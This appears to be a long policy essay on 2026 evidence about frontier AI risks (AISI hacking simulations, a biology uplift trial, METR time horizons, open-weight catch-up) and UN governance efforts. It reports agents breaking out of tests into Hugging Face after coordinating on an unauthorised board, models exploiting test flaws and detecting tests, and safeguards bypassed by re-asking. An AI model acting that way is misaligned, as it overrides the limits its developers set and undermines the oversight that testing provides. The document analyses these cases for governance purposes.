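The simplest hacking tests are puzzles in which a model must exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), no model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time. But each puzzle tests one skill, and a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps and keep track of them all.

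AISI built "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and must take full control of it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

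By May AISI had a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the simulation in six of ten attempts, compared with three for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With so few attempts, luck could explain much of the difference. But the newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves attacks on industrial equipment.

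Neither network had active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. From the April results, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

AISI's hardest simulation, "Zero Energy", answers part of that objection. AISI spent five months building and securing the network of a fictional research company, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike the earlier network, it had strong protections and no planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had broken in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A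 typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15 hours and cost $168, compared with 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the caveats. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security staff to respond to an attack. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations now use. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation, and a mistake in a router's settings let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside.

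The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable for the part of the attack that the models had to carry out, since a larger budget, better software or a human guide could improve the results. It is less convincing for a complete attack from outside, because the router mistake made that easier than AISI intended.

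Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

OpenAI had reached a similar view of GPT-6 Astra before releasing it. In September 2026 it rated the model "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in its safety framework and one it had never assigned before. That was one company's judgement of its own product against its own threshold. AISI's result three months later is stronger evidence because a government body designed and ran the test.

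However, the 2023 premise is about severe harm that people could not otherwise cause, and a skilled team can already break into company networks. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The models clearly lower the price of an attack, so more people could afford to try.

The record of actual attacks also largely fits what Kapoor and Narayanan would expect. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account. The NCSC thinks AI makes such attacks faster, cheaper and easier to carry out on a large scale, but its chief executive blames years of neglected maintenance for the weaknesses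 they exploit.

But their argument also relies on defenders using the new tools to repair their systems, and organisations that have left default passwords in place for years may not do so in time. Attackers using AI have recently attacked the Canadian government, the European Commission and the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, where some online services were down for days. These harms are serious, but people can recover from them.

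### Severity: the biology trial

Recovery would be much harder after an attack with a biological weapon. The first tests of this danger only asked models questions. Experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on AISI's biology questions, and models have since far surpassed them, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But such questions don't measure lab skill, and a person who knows how to grow cells can still kill them through clumsy handling.

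In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested novices in an actual laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use ordinary websites. The other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without some of the safety filters that normally block dangerous answers. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on harmless versions of the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use.

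The trial's main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that is not statistically significant.

Because only nine people finished, this result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Other results suggested a modest benefit. In growing cells, the task where AI seemed to help most, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher success rate on 21 of them. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, although the range of plausible values included no benefit.

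The participants' experience helps explain why the benefit was small. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for a task that required exactly the right ones. People in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, and those with AI thought less of it as the weeks passed.

The trial may offer less reassurance today, because its models are more than a year old and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Newer models might well make fewer mistakes about sequences and materials, though poor manual skill will remain a problem for longer. The trial also supplied a fully equipped laboratory, so it didn't test the difficulty of obtaining materials, on which Kapoor and Narayanan place much of their hope.

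The International AI Safety Report 2026, led by Yoshua Bengio, found general agreement that models can supply expert-level laboratory instructions. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that a new model would help a novice make a weapon. There was still disagreement about how much practical barriers hold novices back. The Chinese-led World Internet Conference report similarly treats crime and failures of critical systems as harms already under way, but says the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks are still poorly understood.

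The evidence therefore partly supports the premise about severity. The newest models can carry out network attacks that used to require experts, but it is still unclear whether the premise holds for biological weapons, the risk that would most justify a licence.

### Unexpected capability: a forecast that failed

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy cybersecurity test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A model solved it the first time AISI used the test. The failed prediction is striking because AISI had tracked models' hacking skills since 2023 and had designed the test itself.

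When the models couldn't break into a service, they also formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

AISI's measurements of the general trend had also gone out of date quickly. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete had been doubling every eight months, nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, almost a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend. AISI stresses that its curves describe past results and are not predictions, and in May it couldn't tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend.

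People already expected models to become better at hacking, and OpenAI had given GPT-6 Astra its highest risk rating before release. But models improved sooner and further than expected, and a regulator needs to know how soon and how far they will improve. A government that had assumed in November that the eight-month doubling would continue would have been wrong within half a year.

Tests have also misled people in the other direction. Someone who knew only models' scores on biology questions might have expected the AI group in the biology trial to do far better than it did.

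### Why one model can score 11 hours or 270

Tests that a law depends on can also give results too vague to use. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI can do without human help, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR records how long people take on each of a large set of tasks, then has the model try the same tasks. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results to find the time horizon.

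METR's estimates of the task length at which one 2026 model succeeds half the time range from 11 hours to over 270. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Testers need tasks that the model often fails to find the halfway point, and the best models now pass most of the long ones. A figure such as 270 hours comes from extending the curve far beyond the tasks anyone has tried.

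AISI has the same difficulty. Only six of the tasks in its standard hacking set take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI could still calculate a time horizon, but only because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which it acknowledges makes models look weaker than they are. In its simulated networks, AISI allows 100 million tokens, and models were still improving when they reached that limit.

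Models sometimes pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task, so the result also depends on whether testers count that as success. The International AI Safety Report found that such behaviour had become more common, and that models could more often tell a test from real use. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, testers could miss a dangerous ability.

Suppose a law imposed special duties on any model with a time horizon of 40 hours or more, the length of a working week. On METR's lowest estimate, this model would fall well short of the threshold. On the highest, its time horizon would be almost seven times the threshold. The developer would cite the lowest estimate, and more testing of the same kind wouldn't resolve the dispute because the tasks are too easy. Somebody would have to write harder ones, which can take months. AISI needed five to prepare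 Zero Energy.

Legislators could deal with this by, for example, presuming that a model is above the threshold whenever it passes nearly all of the hardest available tasks, until the developer shows otherwise. This would protect the public when the tests are too easy, but it would sometimes burden developers whose models are less capable than they look. Lawmakers who find that unfair have another reason to use training compute to decide who is covered.

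Results also depend on when a model is tested. AISI examined two versions of Mythos Preview within a few weeks, and their results differed noticeably even though they had the same name. Goemans and colleagues use the term "elicitation failure" for the wider problem of a developer failing to bring out an ability that its customers later find. They point out that such a failure does more harm as models become more capable. A single test before release would therefore miss much of what a regulator wants to know.

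The evidence supports the premise that dangerous capabilities are hard to predict and detect, most clearly for hacking. Evaluators have still found some of these capabilities before release, so tests are useful, but the difficulty is a reason to repeat them and keep wide safety margins.

### Control: safeguards against misuse

For open-weight models, recent tests support the premise that developers can't reliably prevent misuse. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, occasionally refused hacking tasks, but AISI got around this by asking again. In July 2026, British and American government testers found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting attacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*,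 2026). Even good safeguards wouldn't prevent misuse for long, since users can train them away.

Much less is known about closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. These companies can monitor requests, block suspicious ones and ban users. The government testers usually had such safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities, so their results don't show how well the safeguards work. The safeguards have clearly failed at least once, in autumn 2025, when a Chinese state-sponsored group built elaborate software around Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to carry out attacks, a case that Goemans and colleagues cite. But nobody outside the companies can count the attempts that were stopped, so it is hard to say how reliable the safeguards are.

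### Control: models that broke out of their tests

In 2026 developers also lost control of models that had no malicious user. In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from the outside world and from one another. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack after exchanging messages on an unauthorised board. To METR, they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

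Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. Google and Meta had similar cases.

These incidents are good evidence for placing duties on developers during development. They happened in tests, before there was any customer, so a rule that begins when a company sells a model, or one based on the customer's purpose, would have come too late. Anderljung and colleagues had worried about the theft and internal use of unreleased models, and these incidents add a third danger, which arises during testing.

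The same incidents also support rules on systems. A model can't break into Hugging Face without some connection to it, and the agents could act only through the tools, accounts and network access they had obtained. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, so although the two Astra models broke into all their assigned targets, they couldn't reach anyone else's computers. An inspector who looked only at a model's test scores could miss the danger in a carelessly configured test network.

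Zero Energy also shows how easily people make mistakes with networks, so turning off the internet is not a complete answer. AISI had months to prepare and specialist help, and the NCSC helped review the security design, but a wrong router setting still gave the models more access than anyone intended. That mistake only spoiled part of an experiment. The better a model is at finding such mistakes, the less a developer can rely on avoiding them, so the case for controlling permissions and the case for closely watching the most capable models reinforce each other.

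Governments are not well prepared to limit AI systems or to share information about incidents. The World Internet Conference report assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for limiting what AI systems are permitted to do. The share was equally low for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

The incidents are less clear evidence about the larger fear that people could permanently lose control of AI. The agents went far beyond what their developers had authorised, but in the known cases people stopped them. Bengio's group finished its report in early 2026, before these events. It judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for such a loss of control, and it found experts deeply divided about how likely one was in future. Coordination among hundreds of agents is one of the things that would make a system hard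 to stop, so the summer's incidents should make experts who thought a loss of control unlikely somewhat less confident, though they don't settle the question.

The evidence therefore partly supports the premise about control. It is strong for open-weight models and for mistakes in testing, but incomplete for misuse of closed models that their developers monitor.

### Spread: four to seven months

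Researchers measure how quickly capabilities spread by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. AISI did this in the summer of 2026 with GLM-5.2, released that June by Zhipu.ai, one of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments. On individual hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

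In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field, estimated a shorter gap of about three months on average. It used an index that combines many benchmarks, most of them unrelated to hacking. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because an open-weight model can be close behind on school mathematics or short coding problems and further behind on an attack that lasts for hours. AISI also warns that its figure applies only to hacking, so it isn't an estimate for biology.

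Whether Kimi K3 has caught up with the leading models depends on the measure. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts in July, less than four months after AISI announced that Mythos Preview had become the first model to do so. Four closed models had also succeeded by then. But Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never took full control by running its own code, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

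Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar pattern. Kimi K3 had begun to solve long attack scenarios that no publicly tested model could solve at the end of 2025, but closed models were still better at turning partial progress into a successful attack. Failing nine times out of ten may not matter to a criminal who can try many times, but it probably would to a spy who must avoid detection.

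Open-weight models can also be far cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a full attempt at one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

This is a problem for a legal category of exceptional models, because models don't stay exceptional. In April 2026, Mythos Preview was the only model that could complete The Last Ones. By the end of July others could too, but Mythos Preview was still just as capable of attacking a weakly defended network. A definition that compares models with their current rivals would have stopped covering it at that point, and its developer's duties would have ended. A fixed threshold would still cover it, but would also cover more developers every year, including some that are small or far away, which makes supervision harder.

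Because the gap is so short, a government that delays or restricts a leading model gives defenders only a few more months to prepare. After Zero Energy, the NCSC advised organisations to prepare by finding and fixing weaknesses within hours, disconnecting old systems that they can't repair, and practising recovery from an attack. Giving early access to the people who defend hospitals and power grids adds to their time, as does storing the model's weights securely, since theft could eliminate the gap.

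If the gap of four to seven months held, an open-weight model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that it can't predict from its estimate whether open-weight developers will repeat the large jumps of 2026, so such a model could take longer to appear. The evidence supports the premise that hacking capabilities soon spread. It favours rules that give defenders time to prepare over rules that assume a dangerous capability will stay with the few companies that first produced it.

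## The United Nations: from access to AI to control of frontier models

When a hacking skill spreads to open-weight models within months, it also reaches countries that have no AI developers to supervise and little say in how other governments supervise theirs. In 2024 an advisory group to the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. The seven members of the G7 took part in all of them, and 118 countries took part in none. Those 118 countries each have a vote in the UN General Assembly, and for years they wanted the UN mainly to help them get access to AI. Control of the most capable models became a leading subject there only in the autumn of 2026.

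### Access came first

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024, with the United States leading the drafting. The resolution called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, but treated them mainly as a means to sustainable development and encouraged richer countries to help poorer ones benefit. China led a second resolution that July on capacity-building, which in UN language means helping a country acquire the skills, data, computers and institutions to use and govern a technology. Each government supported the other's text, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote. Neither resolution covers military AI, and neither is binding, because the Assembly can only make recommendations on such matters.

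Guterres's advisory group, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, published its final report in September 2024. It recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a network for training people, a fund for poorer countries and an exchange for technical standards. It also recommended a common framework for data, to help local AI industries grow, and a small AI office at the UN. Guterres fully supported the recommendations, according to the United Nations. The group considered an international agency with powers to inspect and enforce, but did not recommend one. It thought governments might need such an agency later if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

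The same month, all 193 member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology in which they agreed to create the panel and the dialogue. Renata Dwan, who worked on the negotiations and is now at the UN Foundation, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that developing countries hoped AI would speed up progress, which had slowed after the financial crisis and the pandemic. She said some suspected that "safety" was a way to keep them from a powerful technology, and wondered whether this was another nuclear non-proliferation treaty. That treaty, agreed in 1968, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while every other party promises never to acquire them.

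The suspicion had some basis, because governments had already seen one rich country limit access in the name of safety. Since 2022 the United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips on national security grounds.

### A panel and a dialogue

The Assembly created the two bodies in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. The panel must publish an annual report that brings together existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The report must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so the panel can write that safeguards are inadequate but can't tell governments to require better ones. The panel also has no right to examine models, so it depends on government institutes, independent testers such as METR and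 whatever developers choose to publish for evidence about frontier AI.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners, held first in Geneva and then in New York. It ends with a summary by its two co-chairs, so no government has to accept any particular wording. Some outsiders hoped for more than a summary. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed that the Dialogue work towards a roadmap for global governance. One annex to the roadmap would be a common framework for testing frontier models, developed with the scientific panel.

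Both bodies deal only with civilian AI. The UN has discussed autonomous weapons separately since 2013, when a human rights expert warned that they might target civilians, and the talks soon moved to an arms control forum. This separation keeps the most contentious military questions out of the newer bodies, but it suits general-purpose models poorly, because a criminal and an army can use the same model to break into a network. Donmez (2026) reports in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* that Guterres said in Geneva that the Dialogue was about civilian AI but that AI "does not respect that line".

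### The vote on the panel

In February 2026 the United States insisted on a recorded vote on the panel's members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid.

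Uruguay, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, regretted that a vote had been held at all. It wanted international frameworks that would give developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. China asked the panel to make capacity-building a core issue.

Other governments were more concerned about independence. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because Russia had nominated an expert who, Ukraine said, helped manage a leading state-owned bank. The United Kingdom urged the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence, writing reports and handling disagreements. This was good advice because the panel can only persuade, and a government that dislikes a finding will look for signs that a state or a company influenced it. Published procedures make accusations of influence easier to check.

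The panel presented a preliminary report in July. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argued that the report did not establish the panel's independence. Guterres later encouraged experts from frontier developers and safety institutes to engage with the panel. These experts know things that nobody else does, but relying on them makes it more important for the panel to disclose who contributed what.

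### Geneva, July 2026

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) summarises the preliminary report. The panel found no robust way to evaluate autonomous AI agents, and described the environmental cost of data centres and the spread of AI-generated child abuse images and sexual deepfakes. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, most of them voluntary and concentrated at company level. Frontier risk was therefore one subject among several, though Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, emphasised it at the Geneva meeting. He said tests had shown that frontier models could deceive people and recognise when someone was testing them, according to UN India's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

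Estonia and El Salvador chaired the Dialogue on 6 and 7 July. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that more than 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries. The Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, said there were more than 4,000 people from 170 countries. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion of AI before. If so, the meeting achieved its supporters' main aim of bringing in governments that the G7 and the early summits had left out.

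Guterres listed safety first among four priorities in his opening speech, the United Nations reports. He argued that when countries agree on how to test systems and assign responsibility, "safety travels with the technology". But UN News (2026) that month listed capacity in developing countries as his first priority. He wanted those countries to be able to build systems with their own data, languages and expertise. He also called for a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power, warning that the digital divide could "harden into an AI divide", according to L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance*.

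Tammsaar said the risks were very real but that governments shouldn't stop innovation. According to Chatham House, the meeting led to a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives and make their rules more compatible without creating a global regulator. Costa Rica suggested starting with "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Countries would agree on terminology, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and ways to test models in several languages. A developer in Nairobi could then use one set of documents in several markets, and governments could compare incidents from different continents.

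This was well short of the testing framework the Center on International Cooperation had proposed, but nothing on Costa Rica's list depends on US approval.

### The Call for Control

The break-ins by AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer changed the discussion. On 16 September Guterres named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and inequality. Five days later, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* at UN headquarters.

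Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes the text at length. It addresses three groups:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
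- UN members should build on existing bodies and explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The first request is odd because a company can't legally make testing mandatory for itself. Governments would have to pass a law requiring it, and the Call doesn't oblige its signatories to do so. The Call also doesn't set the thresholds. Governments had tried to agree on shared thresholds after the Seoul summit and failed, so the proposed institution would start with one of the hardest unsolved problems in the field.

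Twenty-two leaders endorsed the Call at first, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that 32 states and the Commission supported the Call by November.

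France has sponsored a separate text, the Paris Call for AI Security. President Macron said in November that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it.

The list of signatories shows that concern about frontier models is no longer confined to the countries that build them or to the West. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained his support by saying that his country wants to benefit from AI but that the risks cross borders, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The absence of the United States and China matters more for what happens next, because most frontier developers are based there. Both countries had signed a much weaker text on frontier AI at Bletchley in 2023.

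On the day of the launch, the scientific panel published its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the loss of human control. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Guterres welcomed the brief and the Call together. The panel described July's attack on Hugging Face as "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI. It could publish the brief just two months after the attack because its mandate allows short briefs between annual reports.

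In the Assembly's general debate that followed, 128 of 194 delegations mentioned AI, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). More mentioned AI than climate change, but leaders' views on it differed. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, attacked technology companies for bypassing the UN and its panel, while South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, worried most about uneven benefits. President Trump said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI.

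### The Security Council, 23 September

France, which held the Security Council presidency that month, called a ministerial meeting on frontier AI. The Council had discussed AI since 2023. But this was its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

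The Council deals with threats to international peace and security, so France had to explain why a commercial technology belonged there. It argued that AI makes expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry available to more people, who can use it for peaceful or harmful purposes. The evidence that AI spreads expertise is much stronger for cyberattacks than for biology, but the Council can discuss a threat before it is certain.

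Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises the invited speakers' proposals. Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported common standards for measuring capabilities, fast incident reports, and secure channels for warning governments about newly discovered weaknesses.

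Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted a way for states to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments, and common tests for misuse and loss of control. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. He warned against fear-based stories about AI and thought the biggest danger was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful systems.

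The four disagreed about how open AI should be, but all wanted better information about incidents. Altman's company had caused one in which Delangue's was the victim. The OECD already has a definition of an AI incident, so the UN wouldn't have to write one from scratch, though countries outside the OECD may want a say in the wording.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation describes China's position as the opposite. China has argued for years that the UN should be the main forum for governing AI, but it did not sign the Call for Control, which was proposed there.

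Unlike the General Assembly, the Security Council can impose obligations on every country, but the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto them. It is the only UN body with the legal power to make a government restrain its AI developers, and it can't use that power without the consent of the United States and China, where most of those developers are based.

### Singapore's proposed convention

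On 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that countries should "explore all options", including a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*. He warned that people could lose control of autonomous systems, that rogue actors could use AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and that AI could cause economic, social and political upheaval. He said that systems should be rigorously tested before deployment, that there should be limits on what they may do by themselves, and that people should be able to intervene when a system behaves unexpectedly.

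Balakrishnan did not ask for a pause because he thought it was too late for one, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. He compared safeguards to the brakes of a fast car and the traffic lights that drivers everywhere understand. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* compares the proposed treaty to the UN convention on climate change, which shows both the attraction and the risk of this method. Nearly every country joined the climate convention after 1992 because it required little of them at first, but the first binding emissions targets came five years later, and the United States never ratified them.

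The Council of Europe's AI treaty is also a framework convention, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and China had no part in drafting it. Singapore's proposed convention would be open to every country from the start and focus on safeguards. Balakrishnan acknowledged that countries don't trust one another enough for this yet. He suggested starting with scientific cooperation, comparable tests and rapid reports of serious incidents, and insisted that every country, including those without advanced models, should have a meaningful role.

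By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration asking the General Assembly to start negotiations, according to Biometric Update. Negotiators would have to decide whether countries must accept each other's test results and whether an international body or national governments would enforce the rules.

### An atomic agency for AI?

Balakrishnan said AI may need an institution to do some of the work that the ITU does on technical standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does on verification. The Call for Control asks for similar functions. The IAEA is the more ambitious of the two models.

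Since it opened in 1957, the IAEA has helped countries use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power generation, and checked that they don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Countries declare their uranium and plutonium, and inspectors measure the material, install seals and cameras, and take samples to look for undeclared work. If a country breaks its commitments, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council.

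Governments that came to the UN for access to AI might accept controls more readily if the institution that carried out inspections also gave them training, computing power and a voice in the rules. This would ease some of the suspicion that Dwan encountered, but the non-proliferation treaty made similar promises of peaceful technology, and many developing countries still think its terms are unfair.

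Verification would be much harder for AI than for nuclear material. Testers still can't measure the abilities of the best models precisely, whereas inspectors can weigh uranium. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can also make as many copies as they like, which is impossible with stolen plutonium. Inspectors could look for large data centres, which use too much electricity to hide easily, and check the amount of computation used for training, but these checks would miss many of the gains people make after training.

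The IAEA's inspectors also do most of their work in states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers accept only limited inspections, at sites they offer. An AI agency arranged in the same way could check Kenya and Singapore thoroughly but would have little access to the American and Chinese companies that build the most capable models.

The politics were also easier in the 1950s. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, and the Soviet Union eventually supported it, since neither superpower wanted more countries to have the bomb. Even with that support, inspectors did not discover Iraq's secret weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. The United States and China might someday decide they share an interest in keeping dangerous models from everyone else, but poorer countries would then have good reason to worry about the terms of any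 agreement.

### Guterres's appeal in Barbados

Two months later Guterres and the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, spoke to Goldberg before the summit for *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. He accepted that frontier models from a few American and Chinese laboratories posed important risks. But he said the summit would take a broader view, because AI could also do harm wherever people used it without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions.

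At the close, on 23 November, Guterres called on governments to begin talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists the framework's proposed elements, including shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Countries would also get help putting these into practice. Guterres wanted the framework within a year and planned to recommend it to his successor, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. He leaves office at the end of December.

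The framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. Gill hopes that countries will make different choices but share some features, so that they can compare test results and learn from serious incidents and near misses. The framework would also cover how to handle the remaining risks, for example through insurance or preparations for services to recover from an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan, who want governments to invest in resilience, could support much of this.

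The summit brought together the older demand for access and the newer one for control. Citing the World Development Report 2026, Gill said high-income countries have about 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Giving a country such a team builds capacity and also reduces the harm a frontier model could do there. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reports that Vukosi Marivate, a computer scientist on the scientific panel, said models performed markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. A safety test only in English could therefore miss failures that people in those regions would experience. Local testers could find them, which is a reason to pay for expertise outside the countries that build models.

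When asked, Mottley agreed that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a switch to cut off a foreign model in an emergency. She approached the problem as a customer and wanted the right to switch off a model to be a condition of purchase. Barbados is too small a market to insist on this alone, but a large group of countries could. In a video message to the summit, Macron similarly suggested that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

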